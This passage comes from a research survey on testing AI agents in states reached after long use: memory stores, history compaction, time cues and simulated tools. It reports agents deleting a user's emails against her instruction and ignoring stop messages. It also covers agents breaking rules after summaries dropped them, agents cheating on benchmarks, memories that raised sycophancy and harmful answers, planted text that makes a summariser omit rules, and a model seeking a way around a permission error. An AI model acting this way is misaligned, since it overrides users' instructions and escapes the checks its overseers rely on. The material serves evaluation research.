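Ingestion and testing together cost from $61 (Luna with its harness's built-in memory) to $1,831 (Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code with Mem0), or between 10 cents and $3 per task. A tester has to pay for ingestion again with each new combination of model, harness and memory system. Inserted records are far cheaper to run. Ten short statements probably come to a few hundred tokens, and 300 tokens cost about a quarter of a cent at $8 per million. Most of the expense is in writing and checking the records.

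In one-sided histories, as in recorded messages, the user can't react to the agent. The store will contain the agent's own records, but no complaints or corrections prompted by its mistakes. A simulated user could supply these, but would also introduce distortions.

### Preferences that change without an announcement

Old records can also become wrong when the user's life changes. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) generates six months of conversation, about 4,300 turns on average, for each of 360 simulated users. It keeps a graph linking each user's related preferences, and each life event has a 15% chance of changing a linked group of two to five. The user mentions the event, such as a promotion to chief executive, but not the new preferences.

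The researchers set that 15% by surveying 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Participants rated six preferences that a planned event might affect, then rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the events, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. This is an unusual amount of human data for a synthetic benchmark, although 87% of the participants worked in data annotation or AI training.

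Each of the 4,245 questions offers five replies, and the model must choose the one that suits the user now. If the user's preference has changed, one of the wrong replies suits the old preference. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8% of the time. The outdated reply made up 29.2% of wrong answers, compared with 25% if errors were spread evenly. Average accuracy was 25.1% for changed preferences and 27.9% for unchanged ones, so change accounts for little of the difficulty. The scores are also low by design, because the researchers kept only questions that five models got wrong without the history.

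Li and colleagues ran a matched test that shows more clearly why models fail. For 200 questions about changed preferences, they cut the history down to the conversations expressing the old preference, the one about the life event, and any later ones expressing the new preference. In another version, they added one sentence in which the user stated the change. They also had each model write notes of up to 400 words on the shortened history, with instructions to record changes, and answer from the notes alone.

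| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history (median 117,000 tokens) | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only (median 5,300 tokens) | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations, with the change stated | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| The model's own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Removing about 95% of the text didn't help, so the length of the history didn't cause the errors. Stating the change did help, which suggests that the models had trouble inferring it. An irrelevant sentence in the same place made no difference to GPT-6 Astra, though it raised Gemini's score by 4.6 points. It's reasonable to expect models to make the inference, because when three people saw the old preference and the conversation about the event, a majority chose the intended new preference in 86.7% of 60 cases. Even when the user had stated the change, GPT-6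 Astra got half the questions wrong, so it also has trouble applying a preference it knows.

For this kind of failure, a tester could replace the long history with a short extract and get nearly the same result. The last row gives a reason not to do this for an agent with a memory store. The model lost information when it wrote notes, even when the conversations were short and it had been told what to look for.

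### Agreement and refusals

Bensal and colleagues compared ingestion with an ordinary history. In each of their generated chats, a user expresses a misconception about science or medicine, or a moral view that would excuse bad behaviour. The tested model then gets a multiple-choice question on the subject, along with either the full chat or whatever a memory system extracted from it. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly with no chat at all:

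| What GPT-5.2 received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full chat | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Zep's records | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| MemOS's records | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Mem0's records | 3.5% | 41.2% |

On the moral questions, a few dozen tokens from Mem0 did about seven times as much damage as the whole conversation, so a tester who pasted in the chat would have missed nearly all of the effect. Bensal and colleagues attribute this mainly to the write step, which tends to keep what the user said and drop the assistant's objections. When they made the assistant criticise the user's view instead of supporting it, the rate with Mem0 fell only from 43.7% to 42.1%. When the user also accepted the criticism, it fell to 6.9%. Passing the assistant's messages to Mem0 as if the user had written them halved the original rate.

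*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* found a similar difference with real conversations. The researchers collected two weeks of chats from 38 students, gave models either the chats or a memory profile distilled from them, and asked for advice on disputes in which the person asking had been in the wrong. With the profile, the share of replies that suggested the person was not at fault rose by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33 for Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 12 and 2 with the raw chats. Llama 4 Scout showed the reverse pattern, and GPT-5.1 didn't change significantly with either.

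The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which the researchers suspect mattered more than the profile's contents. Bensal and colleagues' results partly support this. On moral questions, the same extracted records led to the user's wrong answer 31.2% of the time inside the memory prompt and 20.0% of the time when laid out as a chat. Testers who insert records should therefore also copy the wording that surrounds them in the deployed product.

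Harmless memories can weaken refusals too. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) filled five memory systems with ordinary conversations of ten invented people, then sent harmful requests. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 14.5% of the requests without memories and to between 24.5% and 29.3% with them. Across five models, memories raised the rate of harmful answers by 15.8% to 243.7% relative to the rate without them, probably because they make the user's motive seem innocent. In one example, a user's interest in hiking led the agent to treat a dangerous request as a question about campfires.

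When Guo and colleagues added conversations about a single theme, such as money trouble, harmful answers increased mainly for requests related to that theme. A tester who fills a store with random pleasantries may therefore miss the risk to certain users. All five models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may resist better, as GPT-6 Sol did in Mao and colleagues' tests. But in Bensal and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.6% with the full chat to 40.2% with Mem0.

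### Stores that are too tidy

Synthetic stores tend to be cleaner than real ones. Pulipaka and colleagues had a language model add records to each set that would not interfere with the original ones. Rathi and colleagues checked the facts behind their tests against the user's messages and corrected mismatches. These are sensible precautions in a test of memory, but after a year of use, a real store will probably contain duplicates, misreadings and outdated facts.

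Asking an agent to correct a false note doesn't necessarily remove the claim. Mao and colleagues had a user ask the agent, over two turns, to correct or delete a false note. With MiniMax-M3, about three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes afterwards, although later answers relied on them less. A real store may therefore contain both a claim and its correction, whereas a tester would insert only one of them. When Mem0 was given the assistant's messages, it often recorded the user's misconception and the assistant's correction as a single, contradictory opinion held by the user.

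None of these benchmarks based its rate of errors or stale records on real memory stores. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) draws on 2,050 real memory entries from ChatGPT users who requested their data under European privacy law and donated it to the researchers. Testers could insert records like these, or use them to check whether the records their own system writes look similar.

Ingesting chats produces some of the mess in a memory store, but only if there is enough material. Mao and colleagues' first chat has five turns, and Bensal and colleagues' chats have at most four messages from each side. Chats this short can show how a system distorts one claim, but not what happens after it has rewritten its notes a hundred times. *DolphinBench* has thousands of messages per user, but it tests whether the agent remembers, not whether its memories have made it more agreeable or less willing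 to refuse.

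## What is lost when an agent's history is summarised

Memory systems rewrite what an agent learned in earlier sessions, and compaction replaces the older history of the current session with a summary. Both usually preserve what the agent was working on but may drop the rules its user gave it.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, let an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, go through her inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to, but it began deleting emails. In a post that Simon Willison quoted on his weblog, Yue explained that the instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost the instruction.

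The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. The explanation that it had lost an earlier instruction rests on Yue's account alone, and she wasn't certain of it. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier deleted the agent's instructions to "be proactive" and wondered whether she had missed one. The agent also kept running commands after three messages telling it to stop, which the loss of an earlier instruction can't explain. But if Yue is right about the cause, her test on a small inbox could not have revealed the fault, because it never filled the context.

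### How compaction works

Products differ in the details, but the usual steps are:

1. **Trigger.** The harness counts the tokens in the context and compares the count with a threshold. The default in Anthropic's *Compaction* is 150,000 tokens, and the minimum is 50,000. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's test framework, waits until the context window is 90% full, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*. The agent in Nous Research's *context compression and caching* starts at 50%.
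2. **Summary.** A model reads the history and summarises it. This is often the model doing the work, but some harnesses allow a cheaper one. Anthropic's default prompt asks for anything that would help to continue the task, such as "the state, next steps, learnings etc.", and doesn't mention rules.
3. **Fresh context.** The harness starts a new context that contains the summary instead of the old messages, and the agent carries on.
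4. **Repetition.** When the context fills up again, the harness compacts it again, and what survives from the early messages now depends on the earlier summary.

Some text survives summarisation word for word. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* explains that Claude Code reloads its system prompt, its saved notes and a project instructions file called CLAUDE.md after each compaction. An instruction typed into the chat survives only if the summary includes it. Developers can also keep the most recent turns, but Anthropic's *Compaction overview* warns that turns reinserted after automatic compaction lose their reasoning on models that tie reasoning to the exact text before it.

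If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, Anthropic's default produces the first summary at about turn 150, so a 100-turn test ends too early to include one. Prefilling all 300 turns of a real session also fails to test summarisation, because the model reads the full history, which the deployed product would have summarised.

### Rules that disappear with the history

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured how losing a rule changes an agent's behaviour. In each session, the agent receives a rule, does some routine work and then gets a request that the rule forbids. For example, a company bans emails to outsiders, and the user later asks the agent to send a contract to an external lawyer. The agent answers with a single tool call, and a script checks whether the call breaks the rule.

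There were nine rules. Five were arbitrary company policies, such as a spending limit, and four were safety norms that models tend to follow anyway, such as not deleting a production database. The 1,323 episodes covered seven models and seven conditions. These are the four that matter most here:

| Condition | Requests in which the agent broke the rule |
|---|---|
| No rule given | 47% |
| Rule given, full history kept | 0% |
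| Rule given, history summarised | 30% |
| Rule given, history summarised, rule put back | 0% |

The 30% figure comes from 189 episodes and averages very different results across models. GLM-5.1 never broke a rule after its history was summarised, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 broke one 59% of the time.

A separate model judged whether the rule was still in the summary. When it was, the agent never broke it (90 episodes). When it wasn't, the agent broke it 38% of the time (315 episodes). These counts include episodes in which Chen planted text to make the summariser omit the rule, which an attacker could also do. Agents whose summaries lacked the rule behaved roughly as if nobody had ever given it to them. If $s$ is the share of summaries that keep the rule, the violation rate after compaction is

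$$f_{\text{comp}} = s\,f_{\text{kept}} + (1-s)\,f_{\text{dropped}}$$

With $f_{\text{kept}}$ near zero, the result depends on $s$ and on how often the model would take the forbidden action unprompted.

Where the rule appears affects $s$. In tests with three models, compaction didn't increase violations when the rule was in the system message, which the harness kept. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when the rule was a user instruction, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when it came from a tool result. The kind of rule affects the rest of the formula. Compliance fell by 50 points for company policies but only 6 for safety norms, so a test built on widely recognised harms would miss most of the effect.

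#### Which model wrote the summary

Chen also had three models continue from each other's summaries, using the five company policies. The table shows how often the agent broke the rule, with 15 runs in each cell:

| Summary written by | DeepSeek as the agent | GLM as the agent | Claude as the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

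GLM looked safe in the main experiment because it wrote good summaries. When it continued from another model's summary, it broke the rule about half the time. When continuing from DeepSeek's summaries, DeepSeek broke the rule nearly three times as often as Claude, so Chen goes too far in concluding that violations depend on the summariser and not on the agent. A tester therefore needs to use the same summariser and agent as the deployed product.

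#### Short sessions and tight summaries

Chen forced the models to write very short summaries, which probably makes the 30% figure too high for ordinary products. Cutting the limit from 300 words to 15 reduced the share of summaries that kept the rule from 88% to 23%, and raised the rate at which agents broke it from 7% to 28%. Chen defends tight limits as consistent with advice to compact aggressively. But in *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), summaries of 100,000-token histories averaged between about 350 and 860 tokens, or very roughly 260 to 650 words.

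The sessions were also short, which biases the results in the opposite direction because short histories are easier to summarise. One of Chen's "long" contexts had 5,900 tokens, about a ninth of the smallest summarisation threshold that Anthropic's interface accepts. In Wang, Zhang and colleagues' agent histories, up to about 90% of user instructions survived at 10,000 tokens, but the best open-weight summariser kept only 36% at 100,000. A likely reason is that summaries grow much more slowly than their inputs, leaving less room for each detail. In *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (Cim, Topcu and colleagues, 2026), the input grew 48-fold, from 2,000 to 96,000 tokens, while the summaries grew only about threefold. The two biases may partly cancel, but Chen's data can't show which is larger.

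### Instructions that users give along the way

Wang, Zhang and colleagues studied side constraints, their term for instructions about how to carry out a task, such as "show me the draft before sending anything". They first recreated the inbox incident. An agent running on gpt-oss-120b had tools to list, read and delete emails, and the user told it not to act until told to. At 100,000 tokens, the researchers compacted the history with OpenClaw's summary prompt, then sent a message such as "continue", which didn't authorise any deletion.

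No agent deleted an email before compaction, but agents deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions afterwards. From the published counts, they did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the constraint (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the constraint survived (8%). The 37% is close to Chen's 38%, but this is partly a coincidence because the tasks and models were different. The 100 sessions came from 20 random seeds with five follow-up messages each, so they may include as few as 20 different summaries.

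In a larger evaluation, the researchers inserted 15 hand-written constraints into long chats, agent runs and research sessions. On average, 17% of the constraints survived compaction, but the rate varied widely by method. In the published table, GPT-5.4-mini kept about half on average, the open-weight summarisers about 9%, and two methods that only delete text almost none. GPT-5.4-mini's results ranged from 6.7% to 98%, depending on the summary prompt and the type of history.

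To measure behaviour, they asked gpt-oss-120b a question with two possible answers, only one of which obeyed the constraint. They compared four conditions and computed how much of the constraint's possible effect survived:

$$ER = \frac{c_{\text{comp}} - c_{\text{none}}}{c_{\text{top}} - c_{\text{none}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{comp}}$ is the share of answers that obey the constraint after compaction, $c_{\text{none}}$ is the share with the full history but no constraint, and $c_{\text{top}}$ is the share when the researchers added the constraint right after the summary. In agent runs with the best open-weight summariser, these were 60.7%, 46.1% and 98.4%, so 28% of the constraint's effect survived compaction.

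In the fourth condition, which kept the full history with the constraint still in it, the model obeyed 65.1% of the time, which is only 36% of the possible effect. Most of the loss therefore came from the 100,000 tokens between the constraint and the question, and compaction added a little more. Without this condition, a tester would have attributed the whole loss to the summary. Newer models probably follow distant instructions better, so compaction would account for a larger share of their loss.

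The histories were partly artificial, because each long chat joined about 128 separate conversations. A summariser might reasonably treat an instruction from the first conversation as out of date. The researchers therefore also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real GitHub issues, along with the coding runs that resolved those issues. No method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints.

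#### Keeping rules out of the summary

The simplest remedy is to store the rules separately and put them back after each compaction. Chen calls this constraint pinning, and it took about 47 tokens per rule and reduced violations to zero in all seven models. Agents with a pinned rule also completed 99% of the permitted requests, so they weren't just refusing more. But pinning works only for rules that someone can identify and quote, and users rarely label their instructions as rules.

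Wang, Zhang and colleagues had a small model read every user message and add any lasting instruction to a list. With the list appended to the summary, more than 90% of the constraints survived and the model obeyed between 93% and 96% of the time. Asking the summariser to preserve constraints helped less, raising survival on the long chats from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3.

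### Compaction during long tasks

Chen and Wang, Zhang and colleagues compacted histories at points they had chosen. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, instead let agents work for hours until compaction happened during the task. The agents used OpenCode, an open-source coding harness, to reproduce research papers, rebuild programs from scratch or train small language models. The researchers varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At 160,000 tokens, the two GPT models averaged 15 and 28 compactions per run.

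Scores barely changed across thresholds for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens. The older GPT-5.3-Codex, with a window of 400,000 tokens, scored 0.38 on paper reproduction at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more. The study used only a few tasks per benchmark and two runs per setting, so it could have missed small effects.

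Compaction hurt the retention of rules more than it hurt scores. In the program-rebuilding benchmark, the task prompt forbids copying the original program, using the internet and building on the original code. A judge model checked each summary for these three rules. Summaries omitted an average of 0.92 rules after the first compaction, 1.93 by the tenth and 2.65 by the thirtieth, although OpenCode's summary prompt includes an explicit instruction to list constraints that should persist.

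Part of that rise probably occurred because the late summaries came mostly from models that had been dropping rules from the start. Claude Opus 4.6 compacted about five times per run at the lowest threshold and dropped only 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex compacted far more often and dropped 2.73. Losses still accumulate, because a later summary can't restore a rule that an earlier one left out.

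Losing the rules didn't explain why agents cheated in these runs, because the cheating began before the first compaction. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating might even cause the rules to be lost, since an agent that is already breaking a rule has little reason to write it into the summary.

In 44 real Claude Code sessions, 81% of 269 user constraints survived the next summary. The summaries dropped 6.2% of feature requirements, which describe what to build, but about six times that share of instructions about how to work (35.9%) and what to leave alone (36.8%).

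The share of rules that survive a summary thus varies widely between studies:

| Histories | Rules still in the summary |
|---|---|
| Chen, short sessions with tight summaries | 22% |
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues, inbox sessions | 25% |
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues, real GitHub issues, best method | 28.6% |
| Salle and colleagues, program rebuilding, first summary | about 69% |
| Salle and colleagues, real coding sessions | 81% |

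No single figure represents the loss from compaction, because the summarisers, prompts and judges all differ. The last row is the closest to ordinary use of a coding agent, but it comes from only 44 sessions.

### Progress on disk and rules in the conversation

Salle and colleagues argue that current benchmarks don't test compaction hard, because the goal never changes, no user adds instructions along the way, and the agent's work is in files. An agent that forgets what it wrote can reread the files. But a rule against using the internet isn't recorded in the code, so the agent can't recover it if the summary omits it.

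This would also explain why Belcak and colleagues found that very frequent compaction hardly affected accuracy. Across six benchmarks of long tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored within about 6 points of their results with the full history, even though the contexts held at most 48,000 tokens. Their harness copied the original task into every fresh context, so summarising could not remove any rule in the task description.

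Belcak and colleagues accept that compaction loses information. In their example, an agent tosses a coin many times and later has to report the result of one particular toss, which the summary may have left out. Their solution is to keep a record of every message and give the agent a tool to search it, so that nothing is permanently lost.

Salle and colleagues tested something close to this. Before each compaction, the harness saved the full history to a file, and the summary included the file's location. On paper reproduction, scores stayed about the same for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The result for the first two models is unsurprising, since compaction hadn't lowered their scores to begin with.

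A searchable record works well for the coin tosses because the agent can tell from the question what to look for. It is less likely to help with a forgotten rule, because an agent that no longer knows about a ban on outside emails has no reason to search for one before sending an email. The record would help only if the agent or the harness searched it before every consequential action. Task scores can't show whether the record helps with forgotten rules, because an agent can score well while breaking them.

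### Testing an agent after a summary

These results suggest a procedure for testing a summarised state without waiting for a long session:

1. **Place the rule.** Use a rule that the model wouldn't follow without being told, and confirm this with runs that have no rule. Put it where real users would put it, and vary the position. In Wang, Zhang and colleagues' agent histories, one summariser kept 36% of constraints from the first user message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last.
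2. **Force a summary.** Lower the threshold or add realistic work until compaction starts, using the product's own harness, summary prompt and summariser. Inspect accepts a threshold in tokens, but its summaries leave the system message and the initial input intact. A rule placed there would survive in Inspect and might disappear in OpenCode.
3. **Repeat it.** Add more work and compact again. In Chen's experiments, violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds.
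4. **Give the agent a reason to break the rule.** Make a request that the rule forbids, without mentioning the rule, and watch the next few steps.
5. **Run the controls.** Make the same request with the full, uncompacted history, and again with the summary plus the restored rule.

The fourth step is necessary because a lost rule has no effect until the agent reaches a situation the rule covers. Other summary errors show up sooner. In *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026), between 88% and 100% of them first affected the agent's behaviour within three steps. About 90% of the failures were omissions, and in the rest the summary added or changed something. In one coding task, the agent was supposed to remove calls to a function from one file and leave them in another, but the summarised instruction was to remove them everywhere.

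The two controls separate the loss of the rule from other changes:

$$f_{\text{comp}} - f_{\text{full}} = \underbrace{[f_{\text{comp}} - f_{\text{restored}}]}_{\text{missing rule}} + \underbrace{[f_{\text{restored}} - f_{\text{full}}]}_{\text{everything else in the summary}}$$

In the inbox experiment, restating the constraint after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13 out of 100. The missing rule therefore accounts for about 17 percentage points and the rest of the summary for about 13. In one published session, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out, which restating the rule doesn't undo. These estimates are rough because the baseline of zero deletions comes from the earlier part of the same sessions, not from agents that continued without a summary.

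A tester also needs several summaries of each history. Cim and colleagues summarised the same text ten times with the same prompt. At 96,000 tokens, the standard deviation of the summary's length was between 43% and 172% of its average, depending on the model, and the content varied too. Suppose a quarter of summaries keep the rule, and agents break it 40% of the time when it is missing and never when it is present. The true violation rate is then 30%. With $m$ summaries and $k$ continuations of each, the variance of the estimate is

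$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.75 \times 0.4^2}{m} + \frac{0.75 \times 0.4 \times 0.6}{mk}$$

A hundred continuations of one summary give a standard error of about 18 percentage points, and the result will be close to either 0% or 40%. Five continuations of each of 20 summaries use the same number of test runs and reduce the standard error to about 6 points.

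## Clock time, tools and the outside world

Even if a tester copies an agent's context exactly, including its summary, the agent can end up in a different situation because the world its tools act on has changed since the copy. In the refund dispute, the support agent's login to the order system may have expired overnight, and a refund it queued on Friday may have gone through by Monday. The returns page may show a new deadline, another agent may have closed the ticket, and a colleague may have edited the agent's notes file. The customer may have changed too, if she has learned over several months that complaining gets her a refund. None of these changes appears in the transcript until the agent checks or somebody mentions it.

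### The same history on another day

Suppose the agent looked up the customer's replacement kettle and found that it was out for delivery. Her next message is "Is it still on its way?" If she sends this two minutes later, the agent can answer from the lookup. If she sends it three days later, the agent should check again, because the answer has probably changed. If nothing in the context shows the time, the model's input is identical in both cases, so it can't reliably do the right thing in both.

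Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, built a test from cases like this. They produced 1,864 conversations in 76 settings, from stock markets to archives, and gave each one three versions that differ only in the time before the user's last question. At least five people judged whether the agent should call a tool or answer directly. The researchers kept the 3,016 cases with a clear verdict and scored models by

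$$\text{NAR} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\Pr(\text{tool} \mid \text{people prefer a tool}) + \Pr(\text{no tool} \mid \text{people prefer an answer})\Big)$$

If a model can't see the time, it calls the tool with the same probability $p$ in both versions of the kettle question. Its expected score is then $\frac{1}{2}(p + 1 - p) = \frac{1}{2}$ for any $p$. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just above 55%. A score above 50% is possible because in some conversations the right action is the same after any delay.

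Adding a timestamp to every message helped less than one might expect, and no model reached 65%. Most models called tools more often, whether or not the information was out of date. They also called tools more often in longer conversations, with or without timestamps, so they may have been treating the number of turns as a sign of how much time had passed. If so, padding a history makes an agent behave as though time has passed. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may use timestamps better.

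### Where a model gets the time from

A model does nothing between messages. According to *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025), it can estimate how long it has been idle only from the amount of new text or from explicit time markers. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) notes that a model also doesn't directly perceive how much time passes while it generates text.

Recent agents make up for this by using cues such as timestamps. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three agents to estimate how long their own finished runs on 23 tasks had taken. Given the full session, GPT-5.6 Sol was typically off by a factor of 1.07. Without timestamps and other time cues, its typical error rose to a factor of 5.38, and the errors of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 rose to about 2.6. Most of the error for the two GPT models came from short science questions. The stripped transcripts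 also lacked the models' reasoning, so the missing cues may not explain the whole increase.

A constructed history contains evidence about time whether or not the tester thought about it. If a tester replays a March log in December, the tool results carry March dates while the computer's clock shows December. The agent may conclude that nine months have passed, or that something is wrong.

Running time is also a poor measure of how much an agent has done. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told agents to work on tasks for a set period, from about a minute to 60 hours. Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, Sol in 39% and Fable 5.1 in 4%. But in 14 of the 158 Astra runs with readable transcripts, the agent appeared to finish the task and then slept. A tester who needs the state an agent reaches after ten hours of work therefore can't assume that a ten-hour run has produced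 it.

#### Dates that change the answers

The date can affect a model's answers even when the question has nothing to do with time. *Dating the Model* (2026) describes how companies that serve models often add the current date above the customer's own system prompt, where the customer can't see it. Qwen3, called through the provider OpenRouter with an empty system prompt and no tools, reported the current date. When a provider adds the date this way, the model's input changes from day to day even if the tester's prompts stay the same.

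*The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) measured how much each of the 1,096 dates from 2024 to 2026 shifted several models' output probabilities relative to a baseline date. Which part of the date mattered depended on the model. In a pilot, upgrading one software library changed 10 of 32 responses even though the date stayed the same, so isolating the date's effect took care. A tester who can set the date could run the same history under several dates and report how much the results vary.

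A model may also reject the correct date. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that during early testing by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model's replies denied that it was 2025 and accused him of trickery until it got access to the web. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a chat in which the model treated the true date in its system prompt as an imagined future and the user's work as fiction. These are anecdotes about one 2025 model. Still, if a true date can lead a model to treat its situation as fictional, a false date set months ahead could do the same and change the behaviour under test.

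### Moving the clock

The simplest way to simulate a later date is to write it into the prompt, but the agent can find the real date by checking the computer's clock. *SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, 2026), a system from Apple, changes the clock for the agent's whole software environment. When a program requests the time, a small library returns the simulated time. The date in the system prompt, the shell's clock and the timestamps in the memory store then agree, and scheduled jobs start at the right simulated hour. The simulated clock runs at normal speed while the agent or a tool is working, and jumps to the next event when everything is idle.

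Jung and colleagues used it to run MetaClaw, a benchmark of 30 workdays spread over 40 calendar days. A run took a median of 5.9 hours, about 160 times faster than real time. In one run they traced in detail, 70 jumps skipped 39.5 days in 22 seconds. One of these jumps went from the end of a workday to a 2 a.m. job that reorganised the agent's memory. A pasted history leaves out this kind of change.

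To check whether the new clock changes behaviour, they ran 50 scenarios from GAIA-2, a benchmark with its own simulated clock, seven times on each of three set-ups. Pass rates overlapped, and two runs on different set-ups gave different results about as often as two runs on the same one. This is good evidence that the clock doesn't change behaviour in short scenarios. But one published example lasts only 334 simulated seconds, and the clock compressed these runs by a factor of at most 4.3, so the check provides little evidence about a jump of 40 days.

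The false clock also applies only on the agent's machine. If a provider adds the date on its own servers, it adds the real one, and the model may read two different dates.

#### Replaying weeks of real events

A clock can also control which outside events an agent sees. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li et al., 2026) replays weeks of real news, market prices and Reddit posts. The agent can find only what was visible at the simulated time, and time advances only when the agent waits. In one run, an agent based on Claude Haiku had to send a digest every day. It did so for a week, waited three weeks, then tried to deliver all the missing digests on the last day, which a test of a few days would not have shown.

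Jin and colleagues separated several sources of variation, and in every task the largest was the difference between repeated runs of the same set-up. A single simulated month is therefore weak evidence about an agent, even if it contains hundreds of decisions.

The replayed world does not respond to the agent's actions. If the agent warns that a price is about to rise, the price still moves as recorded. That is realistic for an agent that only watches the news, but not for one that writes to customers, whose replies would depend on what it wrote.

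#### Pausing the world while the model thinks

ReLiveGym doesn't count the time that a model takes to generate its output. This is reasonable for agents that act a few times a day, but it would mislead in faster settings. In *The World Won't Wait*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, which took about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of six kinds of video game when the games paused for each response. When the games kept running, it averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) likewise warns that paused benchmarks could rank a slow, careful agent above a fast one that would do better in real time.

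Meta's simulated environment, described in *ARE* (2025), can either count the model's actual generation time or treat every action as taking one second. Running a test both ways shows how much of a failure comes from slowness. A 19-second delay does no harm when a support agent is answering an email, but it might be too long when an agent is trying to stop a faulty payment job.

### Replacing the tools

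Changing the clock in a test doesn't update the data behind the agent's tools, such as the records in an order database. *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (2025) lists the options for providing tools: real services, tools whose results a language model makes up, and offline imitations that keep their own stored data. An offline imitation can carry out real operations on its database cheaply, but people usually have to build and check each one by hand. A language model can imitate almost any tool right away, though its results may be wrong.

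*MCP-Persona* (2026) shows one way to check an offline imitation of a tool. The researchers programmed copies of 14 tools from the workplace app Lark and compared them with 50 recorded interactions, half of which had failed. For each recording, they inferred the app's state and loaded it into the copy, so that any difference came from the tool and not its data. The copies' responses were about three times as similar to the real ones as those of a baseline, which tended to return generic error messages. Accurate errors matter in tests of late states because an expired login reaches the agent as a particular error, and the wording may affect what the agent does next.

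When a language model simulates a tool, it has to get the tool's updated state right as well as its reply. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tests simulators on both. Small mistakes can build up. For example, if the simulator fails to record a refund, that refund will be missing from every later lookup.

### OpenAI's tool simulator

OpenAI faced this problem when it replayed about 120,000 internal coding runs with a newer model. Williams and colleagues couldn't let an unreleased model act on live systems, because it might leak information or damage something, and those are the harms that the test is supposed to predict. Nor could they always rebuild the original systems, since one run may contain hundreds of tool calls that depend on files, servers and other people's work. They had GPT-5.4 produce the tool results and gave it four aids:

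- **The original run.** If the new model makes the same call, the simulator can return the same result, and for a similar call it can adapt the old one. It can also repeat the original failures, such as a lost connection, which often trigger misbehaviour.
- **The code as it was at the time.** The simulator has a copy of the project, including files that nobody had yet saved to its version history. It can actually run commands that don't need a network or other outside state.
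- **A database of past tool calls.** It can look up what a given tool usually returns.
- **Read-only access to network services.** It can check what a request would probably have returned, without changing anything.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, the real final turn of a run and a simulated version in random order, and asked it to pick the real one. The judge wrongly picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid helped by itself, and the gains appeared to add up.

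This is a strong result for realism, with some caveats. The judge and the simulator were the same model, so they may have shared blind spots. GPT-5.4 acted in the real runs and GPT-5.5 in the simulated ones, so the judge was also comparing two models' styles of work. The sample included only runs for which OpenAI had the full state of the code, which were probably the easiest to rebuild. A simulated tool result can also be believable but wrong. If the simulator reports that 212 tests passed when only 211 did, no judge could tell from the transcript, but the agent will stop looking for the bug.

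A judge could examine smaller pieces of a simulation to find where it fails. The detector in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) scores single tool results from a pool in which about half are real. Such scores could show which tools' results reveal that the environment is simulated.

#### When the new model takes another path

Williams and colleagues note that the original run helps less when the new model behaves very differently. If the old model stopped at a permission error and the new one spends an hour looking for a way around it, as OpenAI's long-running model did, the simulator has to work out that hour of results without a record. The simulation is therefore weakest when a new model behaves in new ways, which is what testers most need to see before release.

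The other aids only partly fill this gap. The copy of the code gives true results for ordinary commands on any path. Read-only access may show a service as it is today, even though the run took place weeks ago. It also won't show changes the agent believes it has made. If the agent posts a message and then reads the channel, the simulator has to add the message.

### Worlds with delayed effects

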